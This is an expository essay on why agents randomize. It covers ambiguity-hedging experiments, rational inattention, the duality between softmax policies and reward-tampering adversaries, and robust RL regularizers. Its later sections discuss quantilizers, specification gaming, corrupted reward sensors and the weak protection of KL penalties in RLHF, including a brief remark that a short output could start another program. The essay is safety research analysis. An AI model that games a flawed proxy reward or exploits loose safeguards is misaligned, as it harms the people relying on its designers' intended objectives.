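The coin in this experiment chose the ticket before the draw from the urn. The order doesn't seem to matter much in practice, although some theories imply that an early coin gives no protection. In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the reversal of order axiom*, Oechssler, Rau and Roomets (2019) had people bet twice on a single ball from an urn of unknown contents, and flipped a coin to decide which bet to pay. Varying the timing of the flip, the draw and the decision seemed to make no difference. Few people hedged, although the opportunity was fairly obvious.

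Some people even turn down a hedge that pays more. Oechssler and Roomets (2020), in *Savage vs. Anscombe-Aumann*, let 124 students in Arizona choose one of six bets:

- two that paid $20 if a fair coin landed on a given side
- two that paid $21 if a ball from an unknown urn had a given color
- two hedges that paid $22 and used the coin to pick the color.

For 31 of the students, the hedges paid $21 and the color bets $22. A hedge and a plain coin bet both win half the time whatever the urn holds, but the hedge always pays more. Still, 35% of the students took a plain coin bet and 34% took a hedge. The students' written explanations fitted their choices too well for them to have picked among the six bets at random, although random picking would give similar figures. Students who were averse to ambiguity in a separate hypothetical question were more likely to take the plain coin bet, but no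 more likely to take a hedge. Many apparently didn't see that a hedge had an even chance of winning.

### A hedge that experimenters provide by accident

*Randomize at your own Risk* suggests that hedging is more common than these results imply. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021; journal version 2022) gave more than 400 people a choice between two bags, each with two chips. A correct bet paid €10 on the known bag, which held one red and one blue chip, and €10.20 on the unknown bag, whose contents were secret. One group chose a color and then made a single choice of bag. Half of them took the known bag, accepting a prize 20 cents smaller to avoid ambiguity.

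Other groups chose a bag twice, once for a bet on red and once for a bet on blue, and a die decided which choice counted. Experimenters often pay people this way, but here the die works like Raiffa's coin. Someone who chooses the unknown bag both times wins with probability one half, whatever the bag holds, and gets the extra 20 cents. Only 25% to 29% of people in these groups chose the known bag both times.

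If people had chosen bags at random, the same drop from a half to a quarter would have appeared, but all four patterns of choice would have been equally common. Instead, when the die roll came last, 35 of 87 people chose the unknown bag both times, while only 6 chose it for red and the known bag for blue. Baillon and colleagues therefore infer that about half of the ambiguity-averse people treated the two choices as one problem and used the random payment as a hedge, while the rest considered each choice separately. Rolling the die before the choices rather than after made no significant difference.

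This finding is hard to reconcile with Dominiak and Schnedler's. It comes from comparing groups, so nobody observed the same person avoiding ambiguity in a single choice and then hedging. A follow-up with 215 people, in which the experimenters filled the unknown bag only after picking which choice would count, found a smaller drop of 11 percentage points that could be due to chance. If the main result is right, many earlier experiments that paid people for one randomly selected choice have underestimated ambiguity aversion.

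### Explaining the hedge

People might hedge more if they understood how hedging works. Kuzmics and colleagues tested this with the urns in which a bet on white wins 49% of the time and a coin toss between green and yellow wins 50%. Each of 364 people made a single choice. Some first watched a video explaining that the coin wins half the time whichever ball is drawn. Others watched one explaining that the chance of winning is unknown once the coin has landed. A third group watched both. Some participants could choose to have the experimenters toss the coin for them, while others could only imagine a toss.

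| Choice | No video | Video on the hedge | Both videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, when people could only imagine a coin | 45% | 27% | 58% |
| White, when the coin was an option | 37% | 29% | 23% |
| The coin, when it was an option | 26% | 67% | 55% |

A video explaining the hedge more than doubled the share of people who chose the coin, even when they also watched a video arguing against it. So some of the indifference to coins in other experiments may come from people not seeing that a coin flip can hedge. But 23% still bet on white after watching both videos, although they could have chosen the coin, which gave a better chance of winning for every possible ball.

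After both videos, white was more popular among people who could only imagine a coin (58%) than among those who could actually toss one (23%). Kuzmics and colleagues thought of this comparison only after seeing the data. The difference makes sense if people doubt that they would stick to an imaginary toss.

A hedger should also respond to the size of the ambiguity, because a wider range of priors makes randomizing more valuable. *Hedging Against Ambiguity?* (2023) reports that more ambiguity-averse people chose mixtures more often, but that changing the size of the set of priors had no effect. Changing how the ambiguous options were related also had no effect, even though that relationship determines whether mixing them can protect against ambiguity. People who dislike ambiguity therefore seem drawn to mixing without working out when it helps.

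Agranov and Ortoleva's overview includes another case in which mixing does not help. Cettolin and Riedl offered people a bet with known odds, an ambiguous bet and an even gamble between the two, and about half took the gamble. A bet with known odds can't offset the ambiguity of the other bet, so under the maxmin rule hedging gives no strict reason to choose the gamble, whereas indecision between the bets does.

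### How attention responds to incentives

Costly attention can explain why 23% of the students in Los Angeles switched answers only when the repeats were far apart. Someone who has just compared two lotteries has no reason to look again seconds later, but may compare them afresh later in the session and make a different mistake. Another 61% switched both when the repeats were close together and when they were far apart, which costly attention can explain only if people reconsider each time.

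A more direct test is to change the reward for choosing correctly. Dean and Neligh (2023) did this in the laboratory in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* and found that people adjust their attention to incentives as the theory predicts. In a 2017 version of the paper, they point out that this contradicts models in which attention is fixed, including models where choices vary only because tastes do.

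However, the data do not fit a cost proportional to mutual information, the one that gives the softmax formula. That cost makes two strong predictions:

- If two answers are equally likely and the prize for a correct one doubles, the log odds of being right must double too, as in the earlier step from 73% to 88%.
- Accuracy in a given state depends only on the payoffs in that state, however similar the states are. Suppose you bet on whether an urn of 100 balls holds more red or more black. You should be as accurate when 51 are red as when 90 are, as long as the prize is the same.

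The model that best fits Dean and Neligh's data relaxes both restrictions by allowing a more flexible response to incentives and letting some states be harder to tell apart than others. So the experiments support costly attention as a cause of errors, but not the exact softmax probabilities.

The theory also assumes that people know how much effort their own attention takes. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, tested this by asking people how much they would pay to make a task easier. If someone gets 80% of answers right in the hard version and 95% in the easy one, each extra dollar per correct answer should make the easy version worth about 15 cents more to them. People paid more when the rewards were higher, but by too little, and experience and feedback did not necessarily correct this.

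Online chess allows a similar test outside the laboratory, because time spent on one move is not available for later moves. *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2024) compared the benefit of thinking longer about a move with the benefit of saving that time for later, using data on millions of moves. Highly skilled players balanced the two, but weaker players spent too long on their moves. Having less time also led to departures from the theory, so players of all kinds may balance the two less well under time pressure.

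## Why the same softmax formula fits both explanations

A softmax policy is the best choice both for an agent that must spend effort to be precise and for one that must guard against an adversary who tampers with its rewards. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, proved that these two agents solve the same optimization problem, written in two ways. We therefore can't tell from the formula why an agent randomizes. An agent that randomizes only to save effort also gets a kind of protection against such tampering.

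### Turning a price into an adversary

An agent that pays 1/β for each unit of divergence from its reference policy ρ maximizes

Σ π(a) U(a) − (1/β) KL(π‖ρ)

Now suppose that precision costs nothing, but an adversary learns the policy and then changes the reward for each action from U(a) to U(a) − Δ(a). A positive Δ(a) lowers the reward and a negative one raises it. For these changes the adversary has to pay the agent

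(1/β) [Σ ρ(a) exp(β Δ(a)) − 1]

The price is zero if the adversary changes nothing. It grows exponentially as the adversary lowers a reward, and raising a reward earns a limited refund. (This is the version that Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, use. Ortega and Lee's differs by a constant, which has no effect on the policy.)

The proof takes three steps:

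1. For a given policy, the adversary lowers each reward until going further would cost as much as it takes from the agent. A small extra cut takes π(a) per unit from the agent and costs ρ(a) exp(β Δ(a)). Setting the two equal gives Δ(a) = (1/β) ln [π(a)/ρ(a)].
2. With these changes, ρ(a) exp(β Δ(a)) equals π(a). The policy's probabilities add up to one, so the price is zero.
3. The agent loses Σ π(a) Δ(a), which is (1/β) KL(π‖ρ). What remains is the objective we started with.

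This holds for every policy, so the best policy is the same in both problems. The step from one problem to the other is called convex duality. The KL divergence is a convex function of the policy, so at each policy it equals the highest of many straight lines, one for each possible Δ. The agent then maximizes the lowest of many straight lines, like the maxmin agent with the urn, and the best policy can be a mixture.

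Take two actions, A with utility 1 and B with utility 0, an even reference policy and β = 2. The softmax policy picks A with probability 0.881 and B with probability 0.119. The adversary lowers A's reward by 0.283 and raises B's by 0.717, so both are now worth 0.717. Here is how that compares with other policies:

| Policy | Expected reward if nobody tampers | Worst-case reward for A | Worst-case reward for B | Guarantee |
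|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Softmax (A 88.1%) | 0.88 | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| A 97% | 0.97 | 0.669 | 1.407 | 0.691 |
| Always A | 1.00 | 0.653 | no limit | 0.653 |

If the agent always picks A, the adversary can raise B's reward without limit, since the agent never collects it. Raising B's reward then allows the largest possible cut to A's. The softmax policy earns 0.12 less than always picking A if the rewards are right, but its guarantee is 0.06 higher.

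Ortega and Lee prove that the adversary always leaves the softmax agent indifferent between its actions, just as players are at equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors. The parameter β measures how weak the adversary is. As β grows, tampering is penalized so heavily that the agent can safely take the best action. As β approaches zero, the agent moves toward its reference policy, the only one that gives the adversary nothing to exploit.

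In the urn, a larger prize on black made the hedger bet on black less often and the softmax agent more often. They differed because the adversary there changes the chance of red, which moves the values of the two bets in opposite directions, and by more when the prize is larger. Here the adversary changes each reward separately, with a penalty that does not depend on the prize. The softmax formula therefore describes hedging only against errors of this form.

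### An agent unsure of its own tastes

Economists reached a similar result without any computation or robots in mind. In Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, the agent maximizes

Σ [π(a) u(a) − c(π(a))]

where c is a convex cost function. They call this perturbed utility. If c(π) is (1/β) π ln π, the result is the softmax policy with an even reference. They mention both of our explanations for such a cost: the agent may find it laborious to carry out its choice precisely, or it may want to randomize.

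Their Proposition 7 makes the second reading exact. Suppose the agent knows a baseline utility u(a) for each action, but its true utility also includes an unknown taste shock ε(a). It judges a policy by the lowest value, over all possible shocks, of

Σ π(a) [u(a) + ε(a)] + Σ φ(ε(a))

where φ is what a malevolent Nature pays for its choice of shocks. Small shocks are expensive for Nature, so it saves the large ones for actions that the agent rarely takes. This is close to the variational preferences of Maccheroni and colleagues, except that the doubt concerns the agent's own tastes instead of the state of the world. Fudenberg and colleagues add that it can also represent a wish to avoid regret about the options one passed up.

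The proposition shows that choice probabilities fit perturbed utility with some cost function exactly when they fit this game with some φ, and it shows how to convert one into the other. So an observer who sees only how often the agent picks each option can't tell the two apart, even with data from many sets of options. The tests in earlier sections work because they use something besides these frequencies, such as the true color of the ball or a payoff that ties several actions to one unknown.

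For the softmax policy, Nature's best shock is

ε(a) = −(1/β) ln π(a)

This is why softmax never gives an action zero probability. With β = 2, an action the agent takes once in a thousand times gets a bonus of 3.5, and an action it takes once in a million times gets 6.9. However bad an action is, the bonus makes up for it once the action is rare enough, and the agent then does better by taking it slightly more often.

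Other cost functions can lead the agent to rule actions out. If c(π) is ηπ², an action with zero probability gets no bonus, while the favored action's utility is cut by at most 2η. In the example with utilities 1 and 0, the agent never chooses B if η is one half or less. So the entropy term is what keeps every action's probability above zero, which hedging in general doesn't require.

A softmax agent sometimes accepts the bet on red with a fee, which a maxmin hedger never accepts. In the softmax agent's game, Nature can give the bet with the fee a separate bonus, so that bet is no longer worse than the plain bet in every case.

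### Robust rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers often subtract a penalty, called a regularizer, from the reward to keep a policy random or close to a reference policy. For example, the popular algorithm soft actor-critic rewards the policy for its entropy at every step.

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) extended the duality to tasks with many steps and to any convex penalty on how often the agent takes each action in each state. The best value under the penalty equals the value of a game in which an adversary picks a new reward function and is penalized for moving away from the original. The theorem also covers imitation learning, where the agent is given no reward and tries to match an expert.

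They also prove that the regularized policy is an ordinary optimal policy for the worst-case reward. This is less impressive than it sounds, because in our example the worst-case reward is 0.717 for both actions, so every policy is optimal for it.

Brekelmans and colleagues work out which rewards the guarantee covers. With a KL penalty, the adversary may make any changes that satisfy

Σ ρ(a) exp(β Δ(a)) ≤ 1

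in each state. These are the changes with a price of zero or less. For every reward function in this set, the policy earns at least the value of its regularized objective, which is 0.717 in the example. The adversary has to balance its changes: it may lower A's reward by 0.2 only if it raises B's by at least 0.34, and by 0.3 only if it raises B's by at least 0.86. A larger β makes the set smaller.

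Their grid-world experiment shows what such an adversary does over many steps. An agent crosses a small grid, earning 5 for reaching a reward pill and losing 1 for stepping into water. In the square next to the pill, the worst-case adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. In general, the adversary removes each action's advantage, which is the difference between the value of that action and the value of being in that state, so the agent becomes indifferent between all its moves. A strong penalty lets the agent withstand large changes to the reward but lowers the value it secures. With a weak penalty, the agent behaves almost deterministically and can withstand only very small changes.

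Brekelmans and colleagues also describe work in the other direction by Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), who start from a set of rewards that the designer wants to cover and derive the regularizer from it. Derman and her coauthors also handle changes to the environment's dynamics, by penalizing the value function instead of the policy. For the KL penalty, the two analyses find the same worst case but different sets of covered rewards. In our example, Derman's set contains the reward functions that give at least 0.717 for both actions. Brekelmans's set contains all of these and others, such as 0.8 for A and 0.34 for B.

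### Entropy or divergence?

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, studied the same question for policies that earn an entropy bonus. With a bonus weight of 1, they find that the worst-case reward is the original reward minus ln π(a), which is Nature's shock from Fudenberg and colleagues with β = 1. They also state that such training is not robust for the reward function it uses. To get a policy that withstands changes in dynamics, one has to train it on a more pessimistic reward.

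Brekelmans and colleagues object to some consequences of using entropy in the analysis of rewards. With discrete actions, the adversary can only raise rewards, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, and the covered set excludes the original reward function. Eysenbach and Levine even argue, in an appendix, that a stronger penalty may make a policy less robust. Using a divergence from a reference policy avoids these problems. The adversary then lowers some rewards and raises others, the set includes the original reward function, and a stronger penalty covers more reward functions.

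The two theorems contain the same information about the policy, as our example shows. With an entropy bonus and β = 2, the policy is still 88.1% A and 11.9% B, but the worst-case reward for each action is 1.063 instead of 0.717. The difference of 0.347 is (1/β) ln 2, the constant that separates entropy from divergence when there are two actions. Adding 0.347 to both rewards in any function that the divergence analysis covers gives one that the entropy analysis covers, with a guarantee that is also 0.347 higher.

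Brekelmans's version is easier to use because its guarantee includes the reward you wrote down. The constant also explains the odd result about stronger penalties, since it grows as β falls and moves the entropy set further from the original reward.

### What the experiments add

Husain and colleagues trained soft actor-critic to balance a pendulum using a reward they had altered by adding about 5 to every value of −5 or lower, which made bad positions look better than they were. They then scored the policies on the true reward. Some weight on entropy gave better results than none, but a weight of 1 hurt performance. In a similar test with a simulated running robot, some entropy also helped and too much hurt.

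The theorem explains this only in part, if at all. A pendulum's reward depends mostly on its position and speed, so when the pendulum was in a bad position, the tampering raised the reward of nearly every action by about the same amount. The true reward is then lower for all of those actions at once, and the covered set does not include that case. The benefit may have come from better exploration.

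Eysenbach and Levine's experiments mostly changed the physics. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal before an obstacle was added. The policy trained without an entropy bonus always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the random policy used many routes, some of which still worked. In another experiment, the arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the worst way to move the hole. Both policies coped with small shifts, but only the random one coped with shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimeters, and neither coped with larger ones.

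These policies differed from deterministic policies with added noise. In a navigation task, the entropy-trained policy was nearly deterministic while it passed close to penalized areas and became more random later, when it had room. It often got around a new obstacle. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere to an ordinary policy could also get the agent around the obstacle, but it made the agent enter the penalized areas. Eysenbach and Levine stress that they see robustness only when entropy has a fairly large weight.

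Their test of robustness to changed rewards is less informative. On four control tasks, the entropy-trained policies did well on the worst-case reward and ordinary ones did not. But the worst-case reward is r − ln π(a), and its expected value is the expected original reward plus the policy's entropy, so the test scored both kinds of policy on the objective that only the entropy-trained ones had been trained on.

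### What the equivalence establishes

The guarantee is a theorem about the policy's probabilities, so it holds whatever the designer intended. A company might add a KL penalty only to keep training stable. A planner might follow the softmax formula only because it stops its search early. Ortega and Lee describe such a planner as one that tries to maximize plain expected utility but runs out of resources, and that looks to an outsider as if it had been optimizing the penalized objective. If this planner picks A 88.1% of the time, it still earns at least 0.717 for every reward function in the covered set.

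For the hedge to work, the agent must hide its randomly drawn action from whatever sets the rewards. An adversary that sees the action before tampering can cut that action's reward by 0.347 every time. The softmax policy then guarantees only 0.534, less than the 0.653 from always picking A. A misspecified reward function doesn't react to individual draws, so this condition is often easy to meet.

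The theorem gives no reason to expect errors of the kind it covers. β and the reference policy determine the set, and neither has to reflect any evidence about the rewards. Suppose the designer overestimated A by 0.2 and got B right. This is a simple mistake, but it is outside the set because nothing offsets the lower reward for A. The softmax policy earns 0.70, which is below its guarantee, while always picking A earns 0.80.

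The urn with a prize of 2 on black is a more worrying example. The softmax agent with β = 1 treated the chance of red, p, as 0.5, and bet on black 62% of the time. Its guarantee is 0.78, and the rewards it covers correspond to values of p from 0.02 to 0.50. But the evidence limited p to between 0.3 and 0.7, so the guarantee covers many values the agent could already rule out and misses the upper half of the real range, where a bet on black does badly. At p = 0.7, the policy earns 0.64, which is below the guarantee.

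One could defend the set because it allows for larger errors in the rewards of unfamiliar actions. The adversary can reduce an action's reward by at most (1/β) ln [1/ρ(a)], which is large if the reference policy rarely takes that action. A designer may well know less about the rewards of such actions, but somebody has to check this for the particular system. The derivation holds equally well for a reference policy that someone chose for convenience.

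Ortega and Lee also point out that one can construct an objective that makes any given policy optimal, so showing that a policy is optimal in some game explains little by itself. The adversarial reading explains the policy only if the designer starts with doubts about the rewards. Derman and her coauthors do this by first specifying how wrong the rewards might be and then deriving the penalty.

The two explanations also imply different rules for changing β. When computation takes less effort, an agent that randomizes to save effort should raise β, but one that randomizes as a hedge should raise it only when it learns more about its rewards. A developer who raises β because new hardware has arrived is therefore treating the randomness as noise, even if the documentation describes it as a way to make the agent robust.

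### Agents that do both

*Robust inattentive discrete choice* (Hansen, Miao and Xing, 2025) models an agent that faces a penalty for acquiring information and also doubts its prior. The model, first presented in 2022, penalizes the agent by λ per unit of mutual information and penalizes Nature by θ per unit of KL divergence for moving the prior away from a baseline.

The solution is again Matějka and McKay's formula, except that the overall choice frequencies come from the worst-case prior. This prior shifts probability towards states in which the agent expects to do badly, weighting each state s by a factor of exp(−v(s)/θ), where v(s) is the agent's value in that state minus the cost of attention.

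Let's go back to the ball under dark glass, with a prize of 1 on red and 2 on black, an even baseline prior and λ = 1. Compare an agent that fully trusts the prior with one that has θ = 1:

| | Trusts the prior | Doubts the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on red when the ball is red | 52% | 78% |
| Bets on black when the ball is black | 95% | 85% |
| Expected payoff when the ball is red | 0.52 | 0.78 |
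| Expected payoff when the ball is black | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Information about the color, in bits | 0.22 | 0.31 |

The doubtful agent evens out its payoffs between the two colors, as a hedger would. But it does so partly by looking harder, which is impossible for an agent that can only toss a coin.

The agent's choices also fit ordinary rational inattention exactly. An observer who knew the prizes and λ would conclude that the agent is rationally inattentive and thinks red has a 0.66 chance. Hansen and colleagues warn against treating the worst-case prior as the agent's belief, and doing so would also be a mistake when interpreting the maxmin hedger.

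If θ is infinite, this agent is the ordinary inattentive agent. If λ is infinite, it never looks at the ball and bets on red with probability 0.44, like the earlier hedger who penalized Nature for bad priors. If λ is zero, it sees the ball and always bets correctly. The hedging then disappears together with the errors, because an agent that knows the color doesn't need a prior. So even if an agent stops randomizing when information becomes free, its earlier randomness may have been partly a hedge.

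Fabbri (2024), in *Rational Inattention with Ambiguity Aversion*, models the doubt differently. His agent considers several priors, gives each a weight, and dislikes it when its expected utility varies between them. It pays for information according to the weighted average of the priors, so its attention costs don't depend on its attitude to ambiguity. The solution has an extra factor k(s) for each state:

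π(a|s) = π(a) exp(k(s) u(a,s)/λ) / Σ π(b) exp(k(s) u(b,s)/λ)

In effect, β now varies from state to state. The factor tends to be above one in states that indicate unfavorable priors, so the agent attends more closely in those states.

This leads to a prediction that ordinary rational inattention rules out. Suppose one urn holds only red balls and another holds green and purple balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball from one of the urns, and the agent can bet either on "red or green" or on purple. Each bet pays the same whether the ball is red or green, so an ordinary inattentive agent is equally accurate for both colors. Fabbri's agent may bet differently when the ball is green than when it is red, because the green ball comes from the urn that might also have produced a purple one.

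Dean and Neligh attributed such differences in their experiments to some states being harder to tell apart than others. Fabbri shows that ambiguity could produce them even if all states are equally hard to tell apart. The experiments reported so far don't distinguish between these explanations. Hansen's agent, by contrast, would treat the two colors alike, because its choices always fit the ordinary formula for some prior.

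Fabbri also identifies cases in which aversion to ambiguity does not change the optimal policy. Suppose again that both colors carry a prize of 1, and that the urn is either five-sixths red, with weight 1/3, or one-third red, with weight 2/3. The average chance of red is one half. With λ = 1, the ordinary softmax agent bets correctly 73.1% of the time whether the ball is red or black, so it also wins 73.1% of the time under either composition of the urn. Fabbri proves that the ordinary softmax policy hedges perfectly in symmetric problems like this one. It remains optimal however strongly the agent in his model dislikes ambiguity, and it is also optimal for maxmin agents.

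The agent is protected here because it is equally accurate for both colors. The randomness that remains once the color is known adds no protection, because an agent that saw every ball clearly would win all its bets under either composition.

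## Whether randomness protects against a wrong objective

The softmax guarantee covers only the reward errors that fit β and the reference policy, and a designer may have no reason to expect those. Designers more often worry that the proxy utility, the utility they give an AI system to maximize, leaves out some harm. For example, a utility that rewards an agent for making money on the stock market may not penalize it for causing a crash.

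A policy can limit the damage from any such omission by staying close enough to a safe reference policy. Policies that do this are often random, but the randomness is mostly a side effect. A random policy that strays from the reference doesn't limit the damage in this way.

### A cap on every action

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a policy with this kind of limit in 2016 and called it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of her work, describes it as a compromise between a person and a maximizer. The reference policy might give each action the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer then

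1. ranks the actions by proxy utility
2. keeps the best ones, up to a total reference probability of q
3. draws one of these in proportion to the reference probabilities.

A quantilizer with q = 1 follows the reference policy ρ, and it approaches a maximizer as q shrinks. Each action it keeps has probability ρ(a)/q, except that the lowest-ranked one may have less so that the probabilities sum to one. All other actions have probability zero.

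Now let c(a) be a hidden cost, which may be any number that isn't negative. Since π(a) is at most ρ(a)/q for every action,

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ ρ(a) c(a)

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 therefore has an expected cost at most 100 times that of the reference policy. This bound holds even if nobody knows the cost function. It also holds if an adversary who knows the policy chooses the cost function, as long as that choice doesn't depend on which action the agent then draws.

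Taylor also proved that no other policy with this guarantee has a higher expected proxy utility. The inequality must hold for every possible cost, including a cost of 1 on a single action a and 0 on the rest. In that case it becomes π(a) ≤ ρ(a)/q, which caps the probability of each action. The quantilizer maximizes expected proxy utility under these caps because it fills the action with the highest proxy utility up to its cap, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

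Suppose there are 1,000 actions, equally likely under the reference policy, and the one with the highest proxy utility causes 1,000 units of harm that the proxy doesn't measure. The reference policy takes that action once in a thousand times, for an expected harm of 1 unit. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 draws from the ten actions with the highest proxy utility, so it takes the harmful one a tenth of the time and has an expected harm of 100 units. A maximizer always takes it and causes all 1,000 units of harm.

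The designer still has to choose q. Say the worst action has a proxy utility of 1, the next 2, and so on up to 1,000, and the designer knows only that the reference policy's expected hidden cost is at most 1. Here is what each policy then guarantees:

| Policy | Average proxy utility | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy (q = 1) | 500.5 | 1 | 499.5 |
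| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 950.5 | 10 | 940.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.045 | 978 | 22 | 956 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 995.5 | 100 | 895.5 |
| Maximizer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Going from the top 10% to the top 1% adds only 45 to the proxy utility but 90 to the possible harm. The best q depends on how much better the top actions look than merely good ones and how much harm the reference policy may do.

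### A maximizer with a short message

Saving computation can produce exactly the same policy, because a planner that takes the first action it draws above a threshold is a quantilizer. If a fraction q of its draws pass, it needs 1/q draws on average, and a hidden harm can grow by the same factor. If cheaper computing lets the planner search a million actions instead of a hundred, the possible harm grows by a factor of 10,000, even though nobody meant to weaken a safeguard.

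One can also think of a quantilizer as a maximizer that may output only about log₂(1/q) bits, which is 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. If a pseudo-random procedure draws a long list of strategies from the reference policy, the maximizer needs to report only the position of the strategy it wants. Seven bits can specify any of the first 128 strategies, and the chance that at least one of these is in the top 1% is 72%. With nine bits the chance is above 99%. Conversely, if the reference policy picks an n-bit message at random, each message has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ always sends the best one.

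On this reading a quantilizer is a weak safeguard, since restricting what an AI system may output is an old idea and a short message can still select a dangerous plan. The reading correctly predicts how high a proxy utility the agent can reach, to within a few bits, but it doesn't predict hidden costs. In the example with 1,000 actions, suppose the maximizer chooses from a list of 100. If the list is fresh and secret, the maximizer picks the costly action about 9.5% of the time, much like the quantilizer. If the list is fixed, the maximizer always picks the same action from it. A hidden cost of 1,000 on that action then gives the maximizer an expected cost of 1,000, compared with 1 for the reference policy and at most 100 for the quantilizer.

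A very small q is dangerous on both readings. At q = 2⁻⁴⁰, the message is 40 bits long, enough for a short command that starts another program, and the cap allows cost to rise a trillionfold.

### Entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient

A deterministic policy can meet the quantilizer's bound by always taking an action that the reference policy takes with probability q or more. Suppose q is 0.01 and the reference policy asks a colleague for help 2% of the time. An agent that always asks for help multiplies any expected cost by at most 50, which is within the quantilizer's limit of 100. If asking for help also has the highest proxy utility, the quantilizer itself always asks.

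In the example with 1,000 actions, the agent has to randomize because every action is rare under the reference policy, and always taking the same one would multiply its probability by 1,000. A cap forces a policy to be random only if the reference policy is spread out too.

High entropy without a cap gives no protection. The quantilizer that draws evenly from ten actions has an entropy of 2.3, while a policy that draws evenly from a million actions has an entropy of 13.8. But if the reference policy never takes any of those million actions, each could be disastrous without making the reference policy any more harmful. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a policy has no lower limit on its performance if it ever takes an action that the reference policy never takes.

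The number of actions a policy randomizes over can be a misleading guide to how well it protects against a wrong objective. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a state with a faulty reward sensor. Suppose there are 100 actions, the good state is worth 0.9, and the faulty one shows a reward of 1 but is worth nothing. A softmax policy with an even reference reaches the good state at most 1% of the time, whatever its β. A quantilizer that draws evenly from the two states, rather than from the 100 actions, reaches it half the time. The softmax policy's entropy is almost seven times the quantilizer's, but nearly all of it comes from randomizing among the 99 actions that lead to the faulty state.

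A quantilizer over the 100 actions would fail here too, because a reference policy that picks actions uniformly leads to the faulty state 99% of the time. A quantilizer's protection comes from a reference policy that rarely reaches the faulty state.

### When quantilizing helps

Everitt and colleagues also prove a bound for agents that can stay in any state they choose. When at most one state in a thousand has a corrupted reward, their agent picks at random from the states with an observed reward of at least 0.968, on a scale from 0 to 1. If rewards are spread evenly enough, at least 32 states per thousand qualify and at most one of them is corrupt, so the agent loses at most about 0.06 of the best possible reward per step. A maximizer could lose nearly all of it by settling in the corrupt state.

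They add that randomizing would achieve nothing if chance alone decided which states are corrupt. A fixed choice among the 32 would then be just as likely to be sound as a random one. Randomizing helps when the errors fall in the very states the agent seeks out. This is plausible for a proxy utility, since an action can rank first because the proxy overrates it.

Carey asks what happens if the proxy utility can also be too low. His setting adds a hidden reward to the proxy utility, and assumes only that the hidden reward in human demonstrations averages at least −k. Which policy has the best guarantee depends on the possible hidden rewards:

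- If they can be very bad but never better than some limit, a quantilizer has the best guarantee.
- If they can be very good but never worse than some limit, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the proxy or imitating the demonstrations.
- If they have no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

Hidden benefits are a problem because they can cancel hidden costs in the demonstrations. People's ordinary actions might do great harm as often as great good, so that their hidden reward averages zero, while the quantilizer keeps the harmful ones. With k = 1 and q = 0.01, the quantilizer's hidden reward can average as low as −100 if no action has a hidden benefit, and as low as −1,090 if actions can have hidden benefits of up to 10. MIRI likewise says that quantilizers do poorly when the reference policy's ordinary actions are often very good or very bad.

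Carey's experiments used three simulated tasks with misleading proxy rewards. In one, a car was rewarded for being far to the right, so a maximizer parked on the right-hand hill and never reached the finish. In another, a one-legged robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and fell over. In the third, a pinball player scored by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The quantilizers learned by imitating the human demonstrations with the highest proxy rewards.

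The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better with the robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse with the car and the pinball table. Pinball was the only task for which the theory gives a guarantee, but that guarantee is about the worst case and may not predict the average. The quantilizers also had only samples to learn from (380 games of pinball).

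The robot's controller averaged the moves that its networks predicted for each joint and did not draw its moves at random either. So in the task where quantilizing helped most, the gain came from imitating better demonstrations.

### How much a small divergence allows

Developers of language models rarely set a cap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit a reward model to people's judgments of responses, then train the language model to score highly on it, with a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. The reward model is the proxy utility. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that this training moves the language model towards responses that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are least reliable. The KL penalty is supposed to limit that movement.

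But the KL divergence can be small even when the probability of a rare event changes greatly. Suppose the starting model produces some harmful response once in a million times, and training raises this to once in a hundred. That response adds 0.01 × ln 10,000 = 0.092 to the divergence, and the other responses, now slightly less likely, subtract 0.010. The total is about 0.08 nats, less than a quarter of the divergence between a 90/10 policy and a fair coin.

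The chi-squared divergence, Σ π(a)²/ρ(a) − 1, gives more weight to actions that have become much more likely:

| Change from the reference policy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Largest increase in any probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-a-million event rises to one in a hundred | 0.08 | 100 | 10,000-fold |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 | 100-fold |
| Maximizer with 1,000 equally likely actions | 6.9 | 999 | 1,000-fold |

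The change in the first row has by far the smallest KL divergence of the three, but it allows the largest increase in a hidden cost. A policy allowed the quantilizer's 4.6 nats could produce the one-in-a-million response 38% of the time. The adversary behind the softmax formula doesn't protect against this. For a response whose probability has risen 10,000-fold, it accounts for an overestimate of 9.2/β, and a hidden cost could be far larger.

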